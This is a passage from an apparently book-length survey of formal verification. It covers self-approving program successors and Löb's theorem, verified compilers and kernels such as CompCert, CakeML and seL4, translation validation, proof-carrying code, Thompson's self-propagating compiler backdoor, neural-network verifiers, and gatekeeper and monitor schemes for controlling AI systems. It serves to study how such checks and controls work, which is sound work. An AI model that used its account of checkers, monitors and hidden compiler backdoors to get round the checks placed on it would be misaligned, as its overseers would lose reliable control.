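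Someone who starts at the bottom of the same sequence and wants to justify the next level up needs a stronger assumption at each level than at the one before. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, carried out one such step in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic (HOL). They obtained a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". They first constructed, inside HOL, a mathematical structure in which the statements of HOL have a meaning and everything provable in HOL is true. They then showed that φ means the same inside the structure as outside it, so a provable φ is true.

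The principle depends on the assumption that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. "Provable" in the principle refers to HOL without this assumption, so again the theory that does the approving is stronger than the theory it approves. Ramana Kumar had earlier derived a model of HOL from the assumption that HOL contains a model of set theory, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the new work gets that model of set theory from a simpler axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar also extend the principle to a technique intended for systems that replace themselves, but this requires an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Many set theorists are comfortable with such axioms, but it is still odd for the safety of a software update to depend on them, and people still have to choose the axioms.

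### Probability in place of proof

A parent that needs only a high probability that its child is right can avoid Löb's theorem, because the theorem is about proving an implication outright. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this 2013 observation to Stuart Armstrong, but note that he did not show that any such agents tile. They sketch some basic tiling results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility.

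These results do not answer a verification engineer's question, because an agent may keep its properties from one version to the next and still have started with the wrong ones. Small doubts also accumulate. If each replacement preserves a safety property with probability 0.999, and failures are independent, the property has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand replacements. A formal proof also leaves doubts about the checker and the axioms, but these mostly do not grow with the number of replacements, because every replacement relies on the same checker and axioms.

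### A fixed specification and a fixed checker

The simplest solution is to stop the program from approving its own successor. People fix a specification S, use a checker that the program cannot change, and let a new version run only if the checker accepts a proof that the version meets S.

No version has to prove that the checker is sound, because the people who set up the system have already assumed it. Löb's theorem prevents the program from proving, in the checker's own theory, that all its accepted successors will meet S, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that proof. The program can submit a separate proof about each specific successor.

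The specification S can also be much weaker than the Gödel machine's. It need not require the new version to be better, let alone better over a whole lifetime, so tests can determine whether a version is faster or more useful. But S, the checker and its theory stay fixed, so any gap in S remains for every later version until someone outside the system fixes it.

### Milawa, a prover that replaces its own checker

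A useful middle case lies between a checker that never changes and one that the program may change freely. Jared Davis built an example, the theorem prover Milawa, for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) asked whether anyone can establish in advance that a useful theorem prover is sound. Milawa begins with a simple checker, about 800 lines of Lisp, which accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step. Because such proofs are very long, a user can define a more powerful checker and request that Milawa's kernel switch to it.

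The kernel makes the switch only if the current checker has accepted a proof of what Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, call the fidelity claim. Roughly, given the same axioms and earlier theorems:

for every x: if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is some p that the original checker accepts as a proof of φ

For example, the first replacement accepts the step from "A or B" to "B or A". The original checker has no such rule, but it allows "not A, or A" at any time and has a rule called cut, which combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to give "B or C". Taking A for C gives "B or A". Davis wrote a function that builds this longer derivation and proved that the original checker always accepts the result. He did the same for the other 25 new rules. J Strother Moore, one of the creators of ACL2, the prover on which Davis modelled Milawa,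 points out in *Milawa* that the system never has to generate the long proof of φ, because knowing that one exists is enough.

Davis repeated the process until he reached an eleventh checker, which can run whole proof strategies as a single step. Every fidelity claim refers back to the original checker, so the standard of proof does not slip from one replacement to the next. The first replacement alone required 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes of proofs, and the whole sequence required 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes. Davis and Myreen show the benefit on one example, a theorem about a part of Milawa itself, for which they built a proof at each level:

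| Checker | Size of the proof (million Lisp pairs) | Time to check it (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (original) | not completed; over 25 GB of memory used | not available |
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| Level 3 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| Level 7 | 222 | 1,874 |
| Level 11 | 27 | 163 |

Milawa doesn't contradict Löb's theorem. Its new checkers accept shorter proofs, but Milawa proves that whatever is provable with a new checker is also provable with the old one, or □ₙₑᵥᵥφ → □φ in the earlier notation. Löb's theorem restricts a different claim, that a provable statement is true (□φ → φ).

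Milawa's guarantee still depends on its logic being sound. A consistent theory can prove a false statement, including a false statement that some proof exists. If Milawa's logic did this, the kernel could accept a valid proof and install a bad checker. By Gödel's second theorem, the logic cannot prove its own soundness, so the assurance has to come from outside it.

Davis and Magnus Myreen obtained it from HOL4, whose logic is stronger. Myreen and Davis (2014), in an earlier paper with the same title, proved that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on a Lisp system that they had also verified. The proof covers the logic, the kernel's source code, and the Lisp system's machine code. This coverage matters because the fidelity claim describes a new checker as a mathematical function, while the kernel runs it as a compiled program. If the compiler changed the checker's meaning, the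 claim would not apply to the program that checks the proofs.

The 2015 version of the system has a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp and a verified Lisp system of 8,200 machine instructions. Running through all the replacements took five days, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system. The trusted base still includes HOL4, the processor, a mathematical description of part of its instruction set, about 400 lines of start-up code, and the operating system's routines for reading and printing text. HOL4 has its own kernel, and auditors have found faults in the kernels of some proof assistants.

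Davis designed each of Milawa's replacement checkers and planned the proofs in ACL2 before Milawa checked them. The fidelity claim would also allow a program to propose checkers, but it doesn't require them to be useful, so a checker that rejected every proof would pass. Milawa could not approve a checker that used a new axiom to prove more than the original can, so people would have to decide whether to accept it.

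## Generators and systems that experts have proved correct

Myreen and Davis proved Milawa correct down to the machine code of the Lisp system it runs on. Other groups have done comparable work on software that many people rely on, including a C compiler for aircraft and nuclear plant software, the arithmetic behind encrypted web pages, and an operating-system kernel. Their theorems have a similar form but cover different parts of a system and require trust in different things.

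### CompCert

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one without warning, which undermines any proof about the original. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at the French research institute Inria therefore wrote CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, and proved its translation correct in Rocq. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy defines a program's behaviour as what an outside observer can see: whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", and every input and output along the way. Going wrong means doing something to which the language gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. Whenever CompCert turns a source program into an output program, the theorem guarantees:

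if the source cannot go wrong, then for every behaviour B: if the output can show B, then the source can show B

The implication runs only from output to source because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, give the example of a program that computes f() + g(), where f prints "f" and g prints "g". C allows either order, so the source has two possible behaviours, "fg" and "gf". CompCert calls g first, so the compiled program always prints "gf". If the implication ran in both directions, the compiler could not rule out "fg" in this way.

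Every program has at least one behaviour, so a compiled program can't satisfy CompCert's correctness theorem by having none. But Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every source program would satisfy the theorem. Users therefore have to test whether CompCert accepts the programs they need.

A program goes wrong if, for example, it writes to the third element of an array that has only two. CompCert may delete the write as useless, or the write may overwrite the address from which the program should continue, and the theorem rules out neither. Users therefore need separate evidence that their source never goes wrong. If they have it, and have also proved that every behaviour of the source meets some specification, the theorem extends this to the compiled program. Running time isn't part of a behaviour, so the theorem does not rule out the timing leak that De Moura describes.

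Like most compilers, CompCert works in passes, each of which makes a small change to the program. For each pass, Leroy's team proved that every step of the program before the change corresponds to a sequence of steps after it, with the same inputs and outputs. If every pass preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain. By 2009 this had taken about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Of those lines, 14% define the compiler's algorithms and 76% are proof, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. By 2016 the total was 100,000 lines and 6 person-years. On PowerPC and ARM processors, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 10% slower than those compiled with the widely used compiler GCC at its first optimisation level, and about 20% slower than at its third.

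The trusted base includes the formal definitions of C and of the processor's assembly language. Leroy considers these perhaps the most delicate part, since no proof can show that a definition of C agrees with what programmers expect. The base also includes the tools that turn assembly text into an executable file, Rocq, and the process that turns CompCert into a runnable program. In that process, Rocq converts the proved functions into the programming language OCaml, and an unproved OCaml compiler compiles the result.

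*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines these assumptions in detail. Some are surprising, such as the assumption that a program's request for more memory always succeeds. The unproved code that expands and prints the final instructions is a more practical concern, and it contained most of the faults the paper lists.

### CakeML

CakeML does without the unproved OCaml compiler. It is a compiler for a functional language based on Standard ML, and its creators, who include Ramana Kumar and Magnus Myreen, proved it correct in HOL4. The theorem resembles CompCert's, except that the compiled program may also stop early if it runs out of memory. According to the CakeML project, the compiler has compiled itself inside HOL, which works roughly as follows:

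1. The compiler is a function *compile* in HOL4's logic. The theorem states that for every program s, the machine code compile(s) implements s.
2. The compiler's text c is also a CakeML program, and a proof shows that c computes the function *compile*.
3. HOL4 evaluates compile(c) by logical inference. This produces some machine code m and a proof that compile(c) = m.
4. By the theorem in step 1, m implements c, so m is a correct compiler.

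No compiler outside the logic is used to produce m, so users don't have to trust one. They still have to trust HOL4, the formal description of the processor, and the operating system. Like CompCert's users, they also have to trust the definition of the source language.

### Fiat Cryptography

To open an encrypted page, a browser does arithmetic on numbers of about 255 bits, modulo a large prime such as 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Processors handle 64 bits at a time, so a program has to split each number into pieces and carry between them. Programmers used to write a separate routine by hand for each prime and each kind of processor. They could easily lose a carry that matters on only a tiny fraction of inputs, and random tests are unlikely to find such an error.

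Andres Erbsen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a generator for these routines, Fiat Cryptography, in 2019. They proved general recipes in Rocq, which the generator then specialises. One recipe applies to any prime of the form 2ᵏ − c. Dividing 2ᵏ by this prime leaves the remainder c, so

a + 2ᵏ·b and a + c·b leave the same remainder

and the program can replace the high part of a number with a small multiple added to the low part. For 2²⁵⁵ − 19 on a 64-bit processor, the generator can use five pieces of 51 bits, which leaves 13 spare bits in each word for carries. It also works out how large every intermediate result can get, and fails if one might not fit. The theorem states that for all inputs within the stated bounds, the generated routine computes the right remainder.

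Google uses such routines in BoringSSL, the encryption library of its Chrome browser. They are much easier to prove correct than most software because their specification is ordinary arithmetic, and hardly anyone will disagree about what multiplication should do. The trusted base for the C version includes Rocq, the code that prints the C text, and the C compiler. The routines contain no branches that depend on secret numbers, but an optimising compiler can introduce some, so the proof doesn't guarantee constant running time on a real processor.

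### seL4

The seL4 operating-system kernel is a single finished program rather than a generator. It controls memory and determines which programs may communicate, so one fault in it can compromise everything else on the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, reported that they had proved its C code correct in Isabelle. An abstract specification describes the effect of every request a program can make to the kernel. The theorem, which has the same form as CompCert's, is that the specification allows every behaviour of the C code. The C code therefore never crashes or writes outside its own memory.

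The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, which took roughly 2 person-years to design and write. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, though 9 of those years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof work uncovered another 144. Later proofs by the same group show that the kernel enforces access rights and keeps separate programs from learning each other's data, though these proofs do not cover leaks through timing.

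The original theorem assumed that the C compiler, the start-up code, about 600 lines of assembly and the hardware were correct, so it does not cover attacks on the hardware. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code an unmodified GCC had produced for seL4 matched the C code. Proving GCC itself correct would have made little sense, because it has millions of lines and the proof of seL4's 8,700 lines had already taken about 20 person-years.

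### Checking each translation

Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman had introduced this approach, translation validation, in 1998. After every run of the compiler, a separate program called the validator compares the source with the output. The guarantee depends on one statement about the validator:

for every source and output: if the validator accepts the pair, then every behaviour of the output is one that the source allows

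Leroy shows that an unproved compiler with a validator that has been proved correct gives the same guarantee as a compiler that has been proved correct. As with CompCert, the guarantee applies only to source programs that cannot go wrong. A short wrapper runs the compiler, passes the result to the validator, and reports an error if the validator rejects it. By Rice's theorem, however, a sound validator must sometimes reject a correct translation.

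CompCert uses the method for steps where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A processor has few registers, the fast storage slots that its instructions work on. Two variables overlap if the program needs their values at the same time, and overlapping variables cannot share a register. Suppose variable a overlaps with b, and b with c, but a does not overlap with c. Then two registers are enough, since a and c can share. With hundreds of variables, it is hard to find an assignment that uses the registers well, and CompCert leaves this search to unproved code. A small proved function then checks all overlapping pairs and stops the compilation if any pair shares a register. An error in the search can make the output slow or prevent compilation, but it can't make the output wrong.

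The French nuclear supplier Framatome uses a similar check on a whole code generator. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the company builds software that shuts down reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, each with a simple function such as adding two signals, and a generator turns the diagram into C. An independent verifier then reads the C code, reconstructs the blocks and their connections, and confirms that they match the diagram with nothing missing or added. It also checks the order in which the blocks run. An addition that feeds a multiplication must run first, but blocks that don't depend on each other may run in any order. CompCert compiles the code only after the verifier has accepted it.

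Framatome's verifier shares no source code with the generator, so the two are less likely to contain the same fault. This separation seems to give weaker assurance than a proof, because two teams can misunderstand the same diagram in the same way.

A validator covers only the translation between the two programs it compares. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which checks C programs that the Copilot tool generates to monitor other software as it runs. CopilotVerifier relies on the Clang compiler to translate the C code into a form it can analyse. If users build the monitor with a different compiler or different settings, they have to make sure themselves that its meaning stays the same.

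### Proof-carrying code

Translation validation needs a source program for comparison. George Necula's proof-carrying code, published in 1997, does not. It is meant for a consumer who wants to run machine code from a producer they have no reason to trust. For example, an operating system may accept small programs that decide which network packets to let through. The procedure has four steps:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, for instance that the program may read only the bytes of the current packet.
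2. The producer writes or generates the machine code and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer's checker reads the machine code and derives a formula whose truth would guarantee that the code obeys the policy.
4. The checker tests whether the attached proof proves exactly this formula. If so, the consumer can run the code at full speed, with no safety checks along the way.

Suppose the program reads byte number i of a packet whose n bytes are numbered from 0, but only after testing that i < n. For every whole number i from 0 up, the checker derives:

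if i < n, then i < n

This is trivial to prove. If somebody removes the test, the checker derives "i < n" for every such i. That statement is false, so no valid proof exists.

The consumer derives the formula from the code that arrived, so the producer cannot substitute an easier one. Altering the code in transit will normally cause the check to fail. If the altered code still passes, it obeys the policy. The consumer therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the code or what tools they used.

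Producing the proof is the harder part. Leroy describes the usual solution, a certifying compiler that outputs the code and the proof together. The consumer must trust the policy, the program that derives the formula, and the proof checker. According to *QED at Large* (2020), Appel and colleagues tried in 2003 to find out how small such a checker can be for a practical application. The policies usually concern memory safety, so a packet filter that discards every packet would pass.

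### When the generator changes

| Approach | Work before first use | Work for each program | What the guarantee covers | When the generator changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved generator | proof of the generator | none | agreement with the source | experts repair the proof |
| Translation validation | validator, ideally with a proof | run the validator | agreement with the source | often nothing; new kinds of translation may need a better validator |
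| Proof-carrying code | policy and proof checker | produce and check a proof | the published policy | the generator must still produce proofs |

The seL4 team recorded how much work it took to repair its proof after changes to the kernel. When they added a request that combined a few existing ones, the code took a day and the proof less than a person-week. Another change touched less than 5% of the code but affected many parts of the kernel, and repairing the proof took about 17% of the original proof effort. The effort therefore depends less on the size of a change than on how many facts about the program it affects.

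CompCert's developers have increasingly relied on checkers for the parts of the compiler they want to improve. According to the CompCert project's website, version 2.0 in 2013 introduced a register allocator whose results the compiler then validates. Berard and Kreckel took a similar approach after finding that CompCert copied data inefficiently in Framatome's generated code. In a variant of CompCert, an unproved routine proposes which copies to merge, and a proved checker accepts or rejects each proposal. A separate proved step splits the copies into pieces that each match a single machine operation.

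The proved step made the functions that read incoming signals in a real safety system run 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome's code generator can also sort its variables so that more of the copies are adjacent, which raised the average speedup to 1.90 times. Sorting required no change to the compiler's proof, because the theorem already covers any C program. The proved step also replaced complicated unproved code, so less of the compiler has to be trusted without proof.

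A checker can make even random search safe. CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper and colleagues published in 2023, makes random changes to the machine code of Fiat Cryptography's routines and keeps those that make it faster. A checker proved correct in Rocq then compares the result with the original routine, so nobody has to explain why a change is an improvement or how the search found it.

When developers replace a generator every few months, as they do with AI models, checking its output seems to be the only practical one of these approaches. The kind of check depends on the request. If an AI model speeds up an existing program or rewrites it in another language, a validator can compare the new program with the old one, but if the request is in English, there is no source program to compare against.

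### Faults that the source code does not show

Faults can also be deliberate. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with a deliberate fault that nobody can find by reading its source code. When a compiler compiles itself, the new executable depends on the previous one as well as on the source code.

Suppose an attacker adds two special cases to a compiler's source code. One inserts a back door whenever the compiler compiles the program that checks passwords. The other inserts both special cases whenever the compiler compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both special cases from the source. The executable still contains them and copies them into every later version of the compiler. A proof that the source code is correct doesn't help, because the fault is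 in the executable that translates it.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for such faults, diverse double-compiling, and presented it in full in his 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler of unrelated origin:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result, X, consists of different instructions from the suspect executable, but it should do what the source says.
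2. Compile the same source with X. The result, Y, is what an honest compiler makes of its own source.
3. Compare Y with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, the two files are identical. Wheeler got a match for GCC and found a mismatch for a Lisp compiler with a deliberate fault. A match means that the executable corresponds to its source, though the source may still be wrong. The test also fails if both compilers contain the same hidden fault, so their origins must be unrelated.

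A verified bootstrap such as CakeML's is a stronger answer because its theorem is about the executable itself, and would be false if the executable inserted a back door. But HOL4, which checks the proof, was itself compiled, and a corrupted copy could accept an invalid proof. Rechecking the proof with independently built tools can reduce this risk.

CompCert is more exposed to compiler bugs, since an unproved OCaml compiler produces its executable. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues experimented with running CompCert inside Rocq, which is much slower but lets them compare the results of both methods on selected programs. But Rocq is itself written in OCaml, so the two methods are not fully independent.

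### Proof and certification in aviation

Aviation authorities certify flight software without requiring theorems like these. Under a standard called DO-178C, they examine how the makers specified, developed and tested the software. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools the makers use. Leroy (2014), in *How much is a mechanized proof worth, certification-wise?*, summarises its purpose as giving assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces.

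The requirements depend on what the tool can do wrong. A code generator or compiler can put an error into the flight software. If the software is at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, such a tool must meet TQL-1, the strictest of five tool qualification levels. A tool that only checks can miss an error but cannot create one, so it needs TQL-4 or TQL-5.

The evidence for TQL-1 consists of documented requirements, records that trace each requirement to code and tests, reviews, and thorough testing. AdaCore offers this evidence for QGen, which generates code from engineers' graphical models. AviTrader's *Collins Aerospace selects AdaCore's QGen code generator to streamline model-based development* (2021) repeats the vendor's claim that it saves thousands of hours of testing and other work. Unlike a proof, the TQL-1 evidence doesn't cover every model.

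A proof does not fit easily into this process. Leroy notes that regulators prefer separate teams for development and verification, whereas a mathematician defines something and immediately proves facts about it. The standard also forbids unrequested functions, and a compiler theorem about behaviour cannot show that the output contains no dead code. He concludes that formal verification is not certification but can contribute to it.

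The first such contributions came in the nuclear industry. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* how the engine maker MTU qualified the CompCert compiler for a controller of emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants. MTU relied on the compiler's proof for compilation and on a test suite for the stages before it. For the stages after it, the validator Valex compared the executable with CompCert's assembly code. MTU also used the tool Astrée to check the source for operations that could go wrong, because CompCert's theorem assumes there are none. MTU had run its previous compiler without optimisation because it did not trust the optimiser. With CompCert it could switch optimisation on, and the worst-case processor load fell by about 28%.

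In 2014 Leroy called the qualification of a C compiler for aviation "very hypothetical". CompCert obtained this qualification in early 2026, for a computer in the ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. The project's website describes the qualification as a huge effort, led by AbsInt with guidance from Airbus. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, claims in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) that proofs about source code can now replace certain tests of the compiled code. Other tests remain, and Berard and Kreckel expect that a complete reactor protection system will still need testing, whatever is proved about the translation.

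A qualification applies to a particular version of a tool, which makes TQL-1 poorly suited to a generator that changes often. But DO-178C requires qualification only for tools whose output nobody otherwise verifies. If a qualified checker does all the verification the standard requires, the generator needs no qualification, and its makers can replace it without qualifying the new one.

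## What can be proved about a neural network that writes software

Leroy and his colleagues proved CompCert correct once, and its users have relied on that theorem ever since. Doing the same for a neural network that writes programs is much harder. Anyone with the network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) can calculate what it will output, and researchers can prove some facts about such networks automatically. But these facts mostly concern ranges of numbers, and nobody knows how to express "writes correct programs" in those terms.

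### The missing specification

A language model turns a text into numbers, combines them with its weights, and outputs a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Ordinary software picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Writing a program of a few hundred lines takes thousands of these steps.

Tools that verify neural networks prove statements of the form:

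for every input x in region X: the output f(x) lies in region Y

For a network that advises pilots, X might be a range of distances and speeds, and Y a range of scores. For a network that writes software, X would have to contain, for example, every request for a sorting program, and Y would have to contain every correct sorting program. People can phrase the request in endlessly many ways, and no known formula defines the set of number lists that represent these phrasings. The sorting specification defines Y, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can tell for every program whether it belongs to Y.

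If requests are formal specifications, reliability can be stated as a theorem that whenever the model returns a program p for a specification s, p meets s. One wrong program is enough to make this false, and current models sometimes return wrong programs. Developers can make it true by adding a checker that discards programs that don't meet their specifications, but then the proof is about the checker and not the network.

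### Bounds on a small network

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons, and an output y that adds their results:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose somebody wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval bound propagation works out a range for each number in turn:

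1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. Since relu replaces negative numbers with 0, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.
3. So y lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is true but too loose to prove the claim. The real maximum is 1, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. The method does not account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same inputs, so it allows both to be 1 at once.

Branching fixes this by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. A tool can also split the range of an input. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1. If x₁ is at least 0.5, the two bounds swap. In both cases y is at most 1.5, which is enough to prove the claim.

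The difficulty is the number of cases, which may double with each neuron that could be either on or off. Fifty such neurons can give about 10¹⁵ cases. Halving the range of every input gives 4 boxes in this example and 32 for a network with five inputs. For a small colour image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, the number of boxes would have 925 digits. In practice, a tool stops splitting a case once its bounds prove the claim, so it usually needs far fewer cases.

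Better bounds also reduce the need to branch. The leading tools enclose relu between straight lines, which keeps some of the connection between a neuron and its inputs. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. In the example this gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the tool finds the exact maximum without branching. In a deeper network, the gaps between the lines and the true function accumulate from layer to layer, so the tool has to branch.

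No verifier is likely to be fast on every network. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or c or not b". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron relu(b − a − c) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. If a network has one such neuron for each condition and adds up their outputs, the total can reach 0 exactly when all the conditions can hold together. Further neurons exclude values between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, but every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

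### What the tools prove in competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen tools performed on such problems. Each task consists of a network, a precondition on its inputs, a postcondition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The main track had 24 groups of tasks, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report for the previous year in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

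The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled | Of these, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | scores for each turn obey set rules | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | rephrasings get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 |
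| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | small pixel changes don't alter the label | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | small pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 of 200 | 123 |

Verification works well on the collision-avoidance networks. Their five inputs have physical meanings, so engineers can specify, for instance, what a network must not advise when another aircraft is far away and much slower. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 tasks within about two minutes per task.

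VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG16 tasks allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify. Their designers had reduced the number of layers to help the tools, but had also left out the easiest images. Language models are transformers too. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of these vision transformers.

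The sentence classifiers come closest to handling language, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers drew a box around the numbers for several rephrasings of a sentence and checked whether a classifier with 128 neurons in its hidden layer gives every point in the box the right label. A proof covers only that classifier and that box, not the language model, which might place another rephrasing outside the box.

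Even for images, robustness is a weak property. A network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust against small changes, just as a program that always returns the empty list always returns a sorted one. Researchers therefore also count how often a network is both correct and provably robust. In one set of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, the best network labelled 84% of test images correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 66%. Checking all six took 60,000 verification runs, of which 2,994 reached the 1,000-second time limit. For one type of network, widening the layers raised the share of runs that timed out from 6.6% to 14.3%.

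### Errors in the verifiers

The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the thirteen tools for at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and NeuralSAT had 94. Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, came second and had none in the main track. But the absence of known errors in a few thousand tasks doesn't prove that a verifier is sound.

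The scoring could miss a false proof. A tool called ACT, which finished tenth overall, claimed to have proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But the designers of these tasks had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and warn that the tasks may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Its 200 proofs may be right, but its score is poor evidence that they are.

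Many of the tools also reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs on rounded ones, so a proof can miss an error close to the boundary. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate checker can test. The verifier would then no longer have to be trusted, but the rounding problem would remain.

### Building guarantees around the network

If nobody can prove much about the network, people can try to restrict what it does. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue for this in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which extends proof-carrying code from programs to machines. Hardware would run only programs that come with a proof that they obey the rules. An AI system would find both the program and the proof.

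They also propose extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as an ordinary program that people can verify. Eric Michaud and colleagues tried this in 2024 on small networks trained for simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and obtained working Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks. Nobody has come close to doing this for a language model that writes software.

David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors set out a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

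- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than a certainty. For a program that only has to compute the right answer, the world model is the definition of the programming language, and the safety specification is the program's specification. The scheme then amounts to checking each output with a certificate.

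Reliability is much harder to prove for a machine in the physical world. One group of tasks in the 2026 competition concerns a neural network that steers a drone. The designers supply a function V that works like a measure of energy. If V keeps falling until the drone reaches its target state, the controller is stable. Two tools settled all 80 tasks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the proofs rely on a world model that is itself a small neural network, which the designers trained to approximate a drone's motion in two dimensions. This made the problem easier for the tools, but the proofs don't show how closely the approximation matches a real drone.

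### Objections and replies

A proof is about a model of the world, and Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has an adequate model for the threats people worry about most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, researchers would need to predict its effects on the human body and measure the body's starting state in enough detail for the prediction to hold. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

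Safety is also hard to specify because "harm" has no agreed definition, and a narrow substitute can miss what matters. For example, a rule that a drone must not hit anyone still allows it to film people in their homes. Any physical guarantee also depends on facts that logic can't establish, such as whether the sensors work and whether the machine on site is the one described in the proof.

Supporters reply that the world model can describe one task and allow for a range of possible behaviour, so it doesn't have to cover the whole world or be exactly right. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of a British research programme on these ideas, Nora Ammann calls for models that represent both known probabilities and uncertainty that can't be quantified. She suggests that a specification could limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. She also wants monitors that compare observations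 with the model while the system runs and raise an alarm when the two disagree.

These replies are reasonable for well-understood machines. Engineers already design bridges with safety margins instead of exact predictions. But if a model allows for too wide a range of conditions, every proof fails, because no controller can keep a drone stable in arbitrarily strong wind. If the range is too narrow, the proof doesn't cover all the conditions the drone will meet. A monitor then helps only if its sensors can detect that conditions are outside the range while there is still time to act. The replies are much weaker for DNA, where nobody knows how wide the margin would have to be. Dickson seems right about the most ambitious uses, but his objections are weak against proofs about software, because people wrote the rules that the model has to describe.

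### The Safeguarded AI programme

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is giving it £59 million from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to use AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and so persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI proposes.

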